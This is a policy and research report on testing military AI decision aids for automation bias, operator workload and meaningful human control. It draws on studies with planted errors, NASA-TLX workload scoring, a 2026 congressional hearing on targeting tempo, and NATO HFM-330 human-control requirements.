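The most promising countermeasures make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Buçinca and colleagues tried showing the AI's advice only on request, only after a delay, or only once users had given their own answer. When the AI was wrong, people relied on it less under these conditions than when its advice came with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. But they liked and trusted the less demanding versions more. An acceptance milestone based on operators' trust, like the one Plummer proposes, could therefore favor the worse design.

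Asking for an answer first has drawbacks too. In a study of medical diagnosis, showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own answer or came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them. As a compromise, the launcher aid could mark the object but hide the label until the officer had typed what the object was, and do so only in conditions where the aid often fails, such as among buildings at night.

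In a study of personnel selection, warning people that the AI might make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more made more accurate decisions. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on checking. This was one experiment on hiring, so it is weak evidence about military officers. Still, military AI principles rely heavily on responsibility, and this result does not support the idea that accountable people will check more.

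In the review, explanations performed poorly. Heat maps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Neither offering several types of explanation nor giving people feedback on their trust calibration helped them detect wrong advice.

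Skill at the underlying task seems to protect people better. In one study that Romeo and Conti review, 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds with an AI's help, and those who had trained in wound care accepted its mistakes less often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90 per cent among radiology residents, but it tested only 20 residents, who read written cases instead of scans. These findings fit the West Point result, since the cadets were much better than the public at recognising aircraft. The findings also suggest that officers who use the launcher aid should keep practising image analysis without it.

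None of this directly addresses strong automation bias, where the user has already seen the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest countering it with deliberate friction, using software that prompts users to reflect on a decision or presents reasons to doubt the advice. The launcher aid might display "construction site in last month's image" beside its label. A program would have to test whether officers took the message seriously or learned to click past it. It would have to test the other countermeasures too, since only five of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review concerned national security.

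### A test with planted errors

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, offers a model for a military test. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

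To test the launcher aid, testers would assemble images for which they know the right answer from independent evidence and have trained officers work through them in a simulator. The queue would open with a long run of correct detections. Lyell and Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

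The testers would then plant errors, including silent failures, in which the aid gives no alert when something goes wrong. Officers must be able to find each error using sources they can open in the time available, since accepting an undetectable error is not automation bias. The queue also needs correct advice that officers might be tempted to reject. The table gives some examples.

| Planted event | Evidence available to the officer | Possible mistake | What to record |
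|---|---|---|---|
| The aid labels a crane as a launcher | Earlier images show a building site | Commission error | The decision, and which images the officer opened first |
| The aid leaves a real launcher unmarked | The launcher is visible in the same image | Omission error | Whether the officer searches outside the marked areas |
| The image feed freezes but the status light stays green | The time stamp stops changing | Omission error | Minutes until the officer notices |
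| The aid correctly labels a civilian lorry during an attack warning | Its route and earlier images fit a delivery | Rejecting correct advice, or misreading it | What the officer reports seeing |
| The aid correctly marks a launcher soon after a known mistake | Other reports confirm it | Algorithm aversion | The decision, and any checks before it |

Tests should cover targets the AI misses as thoroughly as false labels. One study in Romeo and Conti's review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than spotting a false alarm. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experience reduced commission errors, but omission errors were about equally common at every experience level. A team of experienced analysts could therefore score well on a test made up only of false labels, which would not measure their main weakness, omission errors.

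Some officers would make the same mistakes without any aid, so the test needs a comparison group that works through the same images unaided. If 12 per cent of unaided officers mistake the crane for a launcher, and 40 per cent do so when the aid labels it as one, the label accounts for the difference of 28 percentage points. The effect on omissions can be calculated the same way. If unaided officers overlook 25 per cent of the launchers, and officers with the aid overlook 55 per cent of the same launchers when it leaves them unmarked, the aid's failure to mark them accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points.

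The unaided group is also better than asking everyone for a first answer, as was done at West Point, because giving a first answer is itself a countermeasure against automation bias. The unaided group would also show whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which people did worse with wrong advice than with none.

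Logging which sources each officer opened, and when, would distinguish weak automation bias from strong. If officers approved 20 false detections but had opened the earlier images for only two, the program should change the display or make checking quicker. If they had opened the images for 18, they saw the evidence and discounted it, so the program should examine training, doctrine and how confidently the aid presents its labels. A short interview afterwards would help distinguish officers who overruled the evidence from those who misread it, a question that remains unresolved in the Vincennes case.

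Real accidents seldom provide such records. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. That outcome alone cannot show whether the crew relied on automation too much, too little or not at all.

Choosing how many errors to plant is difficult. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. That rate produces plenty of data but could make officers suspicious of an aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time in service. Planting errors at the true rate avoids this but requires far longer sessions. A program could spread the errors over several ordinary training shifts, so that officers got used to the aid and did not know which shift counted towards the test. Telling officers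 beforehand that the queue contained planted errors would make them check more than they normally do, so testers should explain afterwards. Testers must also keep planted detections out of any system connected to live weapons.

Planning tools need the same treatment, because errors by language models can mislead experts too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias with a language model even when it was wrong. Testers could write a fictional set of intelligence reports, have experienced planners agree on what a good summary must include, and then give officers a fluent summary that omits a report that a bridge is down. They would record whether officers opened the list of unused reports and whether their plans relied on the bridge. Language models make such material easy to produce,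 as the researchers who tested the radiology residents found with synthetic patients. The testers would need new material for each round, because officers who had heard about the missing report would look for it.

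## Workload, time pressure and the cost of checking AI output

Military standards handle workload better than the other two problems that AI decision aids raise, miscalibrated trust and automation bias. MIL-STD-46855A already requires contractors to analyse workload, and testers have had established ways to measure it since the 1980s. Many of these methods come from aviation, where the usual concern was a pilot with too much to do. Testers can use them to identify an officer who cannot keep up with the queue, but they work much less well for identifying one who keeps up by no longer checking the AI's output.

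### Rating scales

The best-known measure of workload is the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. After a task, users rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and their own performance. They mark each rating on a line with 20 equal intervals, and the mark converts to a score from 0 to 100. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a higher score always means more load.

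Users then see the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the factor in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. Testers multiply each rating by its factor's weight, add the results and divide by 15, the sum of the weights.

Suppose two officers each handle 12 detections an hour from the launcher aid. One opens the earlier images every time, and the other approves whatever the aid recommends. For simplicity, both give the factors the same weights.

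| Factor | Weight | Rating by the officer who checks | Rating × weight | Rating by the officer who does not | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 75 | 375 | 30 | 150 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 60 | 240 | 25 | 100 |
| Effort | 3 | 70 | 210 | 25 | 75 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
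| Total | 15 | | 925 | | 385 |
| Workload score | | | 61.7 | | 25.7 |

A program that aimed only for low workload would favour the second officer's way of working. The performance factor makes this worse, because NASA's manual defines it as how successful users think they were. An officer who approved a strike on a crane without realising it was a crane would report a success, which lowers the workload score.

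The index is still useful for diagnosis. A high rating for time pressure suggests the officer needs fewer entries or more colleagues, while a high rating for frustration may point to a clumsy screen. Officers can give their ratings after the shift while watching a replay, and NASA found that this loses little information. But the manual sets no score above which workload is too high, so the index works best for comparing two versions of the same task. Many testers skip the weights and average the six ratings. That would give the first officer 47.5 instead of 61.7, so a contract that limits workload scores has to specify how they are calculated.

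The Bedford scale, designed for pilots, gives a single rating from 1 to 10. In the version that Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces, the pilot answers up to three questions:

- Was it possible to complete the task? If not, the rating is 10.
- Was the workload tolerable? If not, the rating is between 7 and 9.
- Was the workload satisfactory without reduction? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6, and otherwise it is between 1 and 3.

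Within these bands, the pilot chooses a rating mainly by how much spare capacity was left for other tasks. The boundaries between bands are natural places to set contract limits, such as no rating above 6 at thirty entries an hour. Averages are harder to interpret, because the steps between ratings are not equal and a 6 does not mean twice the workload of a 3.

The result depends heavily on how testers define the task. An officer who approves sixty entries an hour without reading them has plenty of spare capacity and could honestly give a rating of 2. If the task requires opening an earlier image before each decision, which takes four minutes, the same officer would have to answer "no" to the first question and give a rating of 10. According to the magazine, nobody has yet developed a pilot rating scale for testing aircraft with AI. For decision aids, including the check in the task definition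 would already fix much of the problem.

### Task-network models

Rating scales only work with people who have done the task, but early in a program there may be nothing for them to try. Analysts can simulate the work instead. The Army does this with IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. An analyst divides a mission into a network of tasks and enters how long each takes, which tasks must come before it, and how heavily it loads vision, hearing, thinking and movement. The software runs the mission many times with varying task times and adds together the loads of overlapping tasks. The results show where operators become overloaded and where work accumulates.

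This method could expose the problem with sixty entries an hour before anyone had built the aid, but the simulated officer does only what the analyst has entered. On a 0-to-7 scale of mental load commonly used in these models, choosing between alternatives is rated 1.2 and a judgment that weighs several aspects is rated 6.8. If the analyst treats an approval as a simple choice that takes two seconds, the simulated officer never falls behind. If the analyst treats it as a judgment that takes four minutes, and the officer has 48 minutes in each hour for checking, the backlog grows by 48 entries an hour.

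Real officers may judge carefully at first and drift towards quick choices as the backlog grows. An analyst could build that drift into the model, but would need experiments to know how fast it happens. Rowan's Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023), applies modelling to a related problem, automation that takes on more or less of the work as conditions change.

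### From producing answers to checking them

The launcher aid replaces searching images with checking detections, which does not always reduce workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from research on partly automated cars, which also leave a person supervising software. Some studies reported about the same workload as in manual driving.

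The time needed for checking depends on how many recommendations arrive and how long each check takes. Suppose again that the officer has 48 minutes an hour for checking. Suppose also that one recommendation in five is wrong, that the officer chooses at random which ones to check, and that a check always reveals an error if there is one.

| Recommendations an hour | Minutes needed at four minutes a check | Share unchecked | Wrong recommendations unchecked, per hour | Share unchecked at one minute a check |
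|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 80 | 40% | 1.6 | 0% |
| 30 | 120 | 60% | 3.6 | 0% |
| 60 | 240 | 80% | 9.6 | 20% |
| 120 | 480 | 90% | 21.6 | 60% |

At four minutes a check, the officer catches 2.4 errors an hour in every row, so all the extra errors from a faster aid go unchecked. Good confidence scores would help by directing the officer to the doubtful entries, but quicker checks would help more. If software put the earlier images beside each detection and cut the check to one minute, the officer could check every detection when the aid produces thirty an hour.

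The Army has considered much higher rates. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* quotes a news story about a Government Accountability Office report. According to that story, the Army had used AI to identify 55 targets a day and said more advanced tools could raise this to 5,000. At four minutes each, one officer could check 55 targets in under four hours. Checking 5,000 a day would take about 333 officer-hours, or 28 officers on twelve-hour shifts.

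Planning tools save little time if the officer has to read the reports to check a summary for omissions. Suppose reading a set of reports and summarising them takes 90 minutes, while checking a language model's summary against them takes 70. If one summary in five then needs another 40 minutes of rewriting, that adds an average of 8 minutes per summary, and the tool saves 12 minutes on average. An officer who skims the summary for five minutes instead saves 85 minutes, but 73 of those come from skipping the check and the rewriting that may follow. A program that counts all 85 minutes as the tool's benefit is assuming that officers will not check the summaries.

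An officer can quickly confirm that a planned route reaches its destination and avoids a closed bridge, but finding out whether a better route exists may mean planning it again. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) studied this kind of work in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, an experiment with Air Force researchers. They imitated military path planning with a long-distance truck-dispatch task in which participants acted as quality controllers over four scenarios. Checking routes is closer to a staff officer's job with a planning tool than drawing them up would be, but truck dispatchers don't face an enemy who may be trying to mislead them.

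### Low workload as a warning

Checking an aid's advice takes effort, so workload can fall because the aid is good or because its users have stopped checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from an imperfect aid and could verify its advice at a small financial cost. When the stakes were higher, they verified more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported higher workload.

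In the same experiment, showing more about the aid's reasoning made participants verify less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate or change their reported workload. A tester who looked only at workload scores would have missed the drop in verification.

Measuring workload and performance together doesn't necessarily solve this. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, had 28 military personnel complete ten simulated combat missions, some with autonomous decision support and some without. They looked at cognitive efficiency, the balance between workload and performance, because separate measures can miss indirect benefits of an aid. This is a sensible way to find out whether an aid makes a team's work easier, but it can make an officer who never checks the aid look very efficient. If the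 aid is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer who approves everything will also be right 95 per cent of the time, with almost no effort.

Testers therefore need to read workload scores alongside the log of sources that officers opened and the share of planted errors they caught. If workload falls while officers still open the earlier images and catch the errors, the aid has made checking easier. If all three measures fall, the officers are probably checking the aid's output less.

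### Stages and levels of automation

How much checking an aid needs also depends on which part of the work it takes over. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages that roughly follow how people process information. In the launcher example, the software could:

1. acquire information, by collecting satellite images and filtering out cloudy ones;
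2. analyse it, by labelling a truck as a probable launcher;
3. select an action, by recommending an artillery strike;
4. implement the action, by sending the order to the guns.

Each stage can have a low or high level of automation. At a low level of action selection, the software lists every available unit that could strike. At a higher level, it recommends one. At the next level, it carries out its recommendation if the officer approves. Above that, it acts unless the officer objects within a set time, and at the highest level it acts without consulting anyone. A decision aid goes no higher than the level that requires approval. If the software instead treated an unanswered entry as approved after a minute, entries in a long queue could be approved before the officer had reviewed them.

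A decision aid is more automated if it has a higher level of automation, automates a later stage, or both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the example of an alarm that identifies a specific problem, which is more automated than a general warning light. An alarm that also advises how to respond is more automated still.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested whether more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34). The effect on workload was less consistent. Reported workload fell with more automation in six of the 12 studies that measured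 it, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six studies that compared automation of information analysis with automation of action selection. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that the launcher aid becomes riskier when it recommends a strike in addition to labelling the truck. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six studies, because the others did not report how people performed after a breakdown.

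A breakdown also differs from bad advice because people in the breakdown studies eventually had to work without the automation, whereas an officer who receives a wrong label may never learn that anything has failed. Onnasch and colleagues grouped commission and omission errors with other measures of situation awareness, or how well people understood what was happening. The correlation for situation awareness was weaker (−0.29), and two of the 11 studies found better awareness with more automation. Most of the experiments also used students as participants.

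Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should study them directly and base design principles on what they find. On this view, a buyer should not approve or reject the launcher aid because of its stage of automation. But the stages can still help the buyer decide what to compare. A program could have officers work through the same queue with labels alone and with labels plus recommended strikes, to test whether they catch fewer errors with the recommendations.

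The evidence is thinner for language models. No published experiment appears to have measured how staff officers' workload changes when they have to check a model's summaries or plans. Such experiments will be harder to design for systems of AI agents, such as the Agent Network that the Department of War launched in June 2026, because these systems combine several stages. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents delegate work to one another, operators have more to supervise and less time to intervene. They reviewed 240 testing practices but left human supervision for later research, since assessing it requires experiments with people.

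### The September 2026 hearing on targeting tempo

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing appears to be the one listed on the *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* page of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The five witnesses at the hearing came from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was listed as representing the armed forces. One worked for Human Rights Watch (2026), which had called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

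Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of Defense News coverage, reports concern about whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The concern is reasonable, and the arithmetic of checking time supports it. But showing that a particular campaign had this problem would require records of how long operators spent on each target and what they looked at.

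The pace of strikes is better documented. Vision of Humanity cites US Central Command as saying that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran and more than 13,000 by 9 April 2026. The first day's total averages about 42 an hour across the whole force. That rate does not show how many of the targets AI had suggested, how many people reviewed them or how much of that work staff had done before the war. Checking every target would have been possible for a large staff that had prepared the list over months, but not for a small one working from fresh recommendations.

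The evidence on harm is also incomplete. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether American forces had used AI in the deadly bombing of an elementary school in southern Iran. Their question is not proof that AI was used.

The military had already answered the general criticism by saying that humans make the final decisions on targets. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said this while confirming that the military uses advanced AI to process large amounts of data. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

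Cooper's statement and the witnesses' warning can both be true. An officer who receives sixty recommendations an hour still makes the final decision on each one, but has only a minute to make it. To answer the witnesses, the military would have to publish how many recommendations each reviewer handled in an hour, how long they spent on each one, and how often they opened another source before approving a strike.

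## What NATO human-factors research adds

Several years before witnesses raised the question in Congress in September 2026, NATO's human-factors researchers were asking whether officers have the time and information to make a real choice. They call the goal *meaningful human control*. Unlike most people who use the phrase, they have drafted "shall" statements for it, but left the numbers blank.

### Research reports and binding standards

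NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs its cooperative research through seven technical panels, including the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel. Member and partner countries choose which projects to join and pay for them from their own resources, according to the front matter of NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). Temporary teams do the work through task groups, workshops or symposia, each with its own number.

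HFM publications are not binding. NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, a review of AI research from 2010 to 2021, carries a disclaimer that the research is not NATO's official position. By contrast, members that ratify a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) undertake to implement a standard, subject to any reservations they record, and do so through their own regulations and contracts. An HFM report could supply the content of a STANAG, but members would still have to negotiate and adopt the agreement.

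NATO appears to have no standard in force specifically for AI decision aids. In its official text on autonomous systems, a related field, NATO lists the adoption of relevant standards and doctrine among its "desired outcomes". Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that the alliance has largely got allied machines to work together but has not settled whose authority they act under. If two allies operate the same kill chain but have different thresholds for permitting a lethal action, it is unclear whose threshold applies.

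A shared decision aid could raise the same problem. Officers from two countries might work from the same queue, with only one country requiring its officers to open a second source before nominating a target. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. But each state would first need to set a specific threshold, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague for software to apply.

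### From an exploratory team to HFM-330

The work began with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (van Diggelen, 2019) lists the team's participants as the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, and British, Dutch, German and Swedish research bodies. Van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, used the example of a warship approached by small boats. Some are probably fishing boats and one is probably a fast attack craft. The crew has little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them. An AI that labelled the boats would be a decision aid, and it would leave the crew with much the same problem as the officer looking at the truck.

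A workshop on the same subject (HFM-322) and a research task group (HFM-330) followed. HFM-330 worked for four years with members from at least seven countries, including Australia, a NATO partner but not a member. STO published the group's report in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026.

Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), give the group's working description of human control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Boardman was a member of HFM-330. People have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. The paper contrasts this with "nominal" control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy. That person lacks the time, understanding or power to change the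 result but may still take the blame.

The description suits a robot better than a decision aid. The launcher aid does nothing to the outside world until the officer acts, so the officer can always prevent a strike. The danger is that the aid influences the officer, because its label shapes what the officer sees in the picture.

Boardman and McNeish presented their paper at HFM-377, a symposium on meaningful human control in information warfare, where Chiou and Lee also presented their work on trust. According to NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the symposium drew contributions from 180 participants in 28 countries. Much of the discussion concerned influence operations and access to social media data, but participants also treated human control as essential to interpreting data, which is what decision aids are for. They feared that human factors would become "the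 first victim of speed (again)" and called for "robust evaluation metrics" to measure human control.

### Six dimensions of control

The exploratory team divided human control into six dimensions, which Boardman and a Dstl colleague, Butcher, had set out in an earlier paper. Each dimension is a matter of degree. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the launcher aid.

| Dimension | Meaning | The officer on the night shift |
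|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The person can choose among all the available courses of action | Can accept, reject or check any detection |
| Ability to affect the system | The person can change its behaviour, at the time or in advance | Can correct a label, or turn off strike recommendations for towns |
| Time | The person has long enough to take in information, decide and act | Has one minute an entry at sixty an hour, but needs four to check |
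| Understanding of the situation | The person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice | Knows that the site was a building site last month |
| Understanding of the system | The person can judge where its information comes from and how accurate it is | Knows that the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time among buildings at night |
| Prediction | The person can foresee how it will behave in different circumstances | Expects it to mistake cranes for launchers |

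The last two dimensions relate to trust calibration, and time relates to workload. None fully covers automation bias, because all six describe what a person is able to do. An officer with four minutes, good images and a correct idea of the aid's accuracy could still approve every detection without checking it. To find out whether officers check detections when they can, a program would need the log of opened sources and the planted errors.

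HFM-330 turned the dimensions into example system requirements, with square brackets around the criteria that each project must make measurable. Under the example requirement for time, a system containing AI "SHALL" give an appropriately trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, make the necessary decisions and carry them out.

For the launcher aid, a program could set the bracketed time by measuring how long trained officers take to check an entry properly. If they needed four minutes, the supplier might show that the software keeps every entry open for at least that long and claim to have met the requirement, even if entries arrived faster than officers could check them. The requirement therefore has to specify how fast entries arrive and how many officers share them, which depend on the enemy's trucks and the unit's staffing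 and are outside the supplier's control.

Freedom of choice is easy to satisfy on paper for detections, since an officer can always reject one. The criterion is more useful for the planning tool. If the tool offers three courses of action, the officer can choose one or write a fourth, but writing a fourth requires time and some reason to think the three are not enough.

The requirements omit some of what the definitions include. The dimension of system understanding includes the "provenance, quality and accuracy" of the information and the reasons for a recommendation. The matching requirement is only for enough information to develop a sufficiently accurate understanding of the system's state. A supplier could try to meet it with a panel of green status lights. Directive 3000.09's clause on system feedback has the same weakness. A buyer who uses the example should add provenance, quality,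 accuracy and the reasons for a recommendation to the requirement.

### The 17 methods and the life cycle

HFM-330's report presents 17 possible methods for securing meaningful human control. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, they cover technical design, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group treats control as a property of people, organisations and technology together. In its view, control needs attention throughout a system's life and cannot be added as a single feature.

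Boardman and McNeish describe the group's life cycle in six stages. The table gives each stage's main work, an example for the launcher aid, and the problem the example would most directly address. The examples and the last column are interpretations.

| Stage | Work that affects human control | Example for the launcher aid | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, policy, doctrine and culture | Leaders set the rules that influence every other stage, and review them regularly | Doctrine requires a second source before an approval | Automation bias |
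| Design and development | Designers analyse tasks, divide work between people and software, and review the risk of losing human control | The software puts earlier images beside each detection | Workload |
| Testing and evaluation | Testers formally assess human control across the full range of uses and environments | Officers work through a queue that includes false labels in towns at night | Automation bias |
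| Training, rehearsal and mission planning | Units train and test operators and commanders for the particular theatre | Officers practise with local images of cranes and launchers | Trust calibration |
| Mission execution | Commanders monitor and intervene, or set limits in advance | A commander turns off low-confidence detections when the queue grows too long | Workload |
| Debrief | Units review how people used the system and report any loss of control | Analysts compare last week's approvals with later evidence | Trust calibration |

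Much of the design stage repeats MIL-STD-46855A, which already requires task analysis and an allocation of functions, but the testing stage adds more. Boardman and McNeish observe that tests typically focus on compliance with requirements and regulations. They want testers to assess also whether the human role is appropriate for the intended uses. A test team with that instruction could object to a launcher aid that met every clause of its contract but whose recommendations officers approved without checking them.

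The debrief also requires reassessing control after a developer retrains the model or a unit moves to a new environment. The United States plans rapid model updates, so this review would be almost continuous. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be difficult, and they list it among the problems that need more research.

They also warn that people who can control each system separately can lose control when the systems are connected. Suppose the launcher aid's false detection goes into an intelligence database, and a language model includes it in the morning summary. The planning officer reads that there is a launcher in the town, opens the map and finds one marked there. The summary and the map seem to confirm each other, but both come from the same picture of a crane. Testing the launcher aid and the summary tool separately would not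 reveal this.

The methods differ in maturity. Task analysis and user testing have decades of practice behind them. Situation awareness also has established measures. In one, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants what was happening. For the launcher aid, they could ask which of the last ten detections had evidence against them. The newer material is mostly proposals. Boardman and McNeish describe their requirements as examples and report no trial of them. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the task group hopes its methods will become a basis for further research into practical solutions.

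### The bow-tie model

HFM-330's report also introduces a "holistic bow-tie model". Several members of the group describe a version of it in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). The model starts with a feedback loop in which a person or machine perceives a situation, thinks, and acts to push it towards a good outcome. It adds a second loop so that human and machine can work together, then places the pair within organisations and society.

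The two loops can run at different speeds and have different biases. The launcher aid may label an image in a second while the officer's loop takes four minutes, so the queue grows even when both loops work properly. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that people and machines need a common workspace in which each can detect when the other is going wrong. The officer can correct the aid through the screen, but the aid can detect that the officer has stopped looking only if someone designs it to.

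The bow tie comes from safety analysis in the chemical industry. Analysts put a critical event at the knot, its possible causes on the left, and what could limit its consequences on the right. For the launcher aid, the knot might be an officer's approval of a false label. The left side would include poor night images, a long queue, training that didn't cover cranes, and doctrine that rewards speed. On the right, an artillery officer might question the target, a commander might cancel the strike, and an investigation might prevent the same mistake from happening again.

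Such a diagram is useful for finding gaps. If a program has six measures on the left and only the investigation on the right, one hurried approval can lead straight to a strike. But the diagram looks the same regardless of how well each measure works. Suppose the officer rejects 40 of 100 false labels. If a second reviewer catches half of the remaining 60, 30 get through. If the second reviewer sees the label and the first officer's approval, and so catches only one in ten, 54 get through.

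Flemisch and colleagues caution about hindsight. A decision to act or not to act can turn out right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes, and in a fast-moving situation people often learn only afterwards which one they have. Judging a program's officers by outcomes would mean praising the one who approved a real launcher without looking.

The chapter's clearest warning about automation bias comes from road vehicles. Some of the same researchers earlier described an "unsafe valley" between cars that need a driver's full attention and cars that can manage for a while without it. Drivers of these in-between cars have little to do but must be ready to correct the software at any moment. After an automated test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety operator's complacency was central to the investigation. An officer using the launcher aid could be in a similar position.

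### TNO's team design patterns

A program that wants human control also has to decide when people exercise it, how many share it and whether they specify actions or goals. HFM-330's opening chapter uses these three distinctions. van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, use similar choices to define five patterns, each of which makes different demands on people:

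1. In real-time control, one person watches and directs the machine, and needs good awareness of the current situation.
2. In distributed real-time control, a team shares the job. Nobody has to know everything, but the team as a whole must.
3. In prior control, a person gives detailed instructions beforehand and has to imagine what the machine might meet.
4. In goal-based control, the person sets a goal and leaves the machine to choose how to reach it. This also requires an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions.
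5. In human-machine teaming, both work together and coordinate when necessary. The person needs justified trust in the machine as a team member.

The patterns were written for robots and weapons, but the second fits the launcher aid well. The example given for it is the Reaper drone, whose pilot and sensor operator work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. At the division headquarters, an image analyst might know that the site has a crane, an intelligence officer might know which launchers are in the area, and the officer on the night shift might know neither. The team can use this knowledge to reject the false label only if it reaches the night-shift officer before the approval. A test of this pattern should give different pieces of the evidence to different people and record whether they pass them on, because a test with one officer and a complete file would not reveal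 the problem.

The third pattern could help with the queue. A commander might instruct the aid in advance not to recommend strikes near a hospital, or to hold back detections below a certain confidence. Such filters save time but can become wrong when the situation changes. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that searches for radars for up to two hours, a limit that makes it easier for its user to foresee what it may encounter. A headquarters could similarly make each filter expire after a few hours unless someone renews it.

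The planning tool resembles the fourth pattern. An officer asks for a summary of the week's reports, and the language model determines what is left out. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this kind of control requires explainable AI. Unlike someone who sends out a robot, the planning officer can inspect the result before anybody acts on it, but this helps only if someone compares the summary with the reports.

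The researchers advise designers to use the later patterns only for a compelling reason, such as a fast tempo or a large number of systems, because each successive pattern makes design, testing and assigning responsibility harder. The first two patterns depend on situation awareness, which the researchers consider relatively well understood. The third and fourth require anticipation and system understanding, on which they want more research. They judged the fifth not yet feasible, partly because language models were poor team members. Language models have improved greatly since then, but justified trust still takes time to develop.

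The paper does not compare the patterns experimentally. It helps a program identify, before anyone designs a screen, what people will need to know. Van Diggelen and other TNO researchers have also proposed methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control, as a first step towards standards.

### British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence could make such ideas mandatory through two documents. Defence Standard 00-251 covers human factors integration, the British counterpart of HSI, and binds a supplier when a contract cites it. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, binds the ministry's own staff. Its requirements apply to a supplier only if staff write them into a contract, so a program's AI and human factors specialists would need to agree on the wording.

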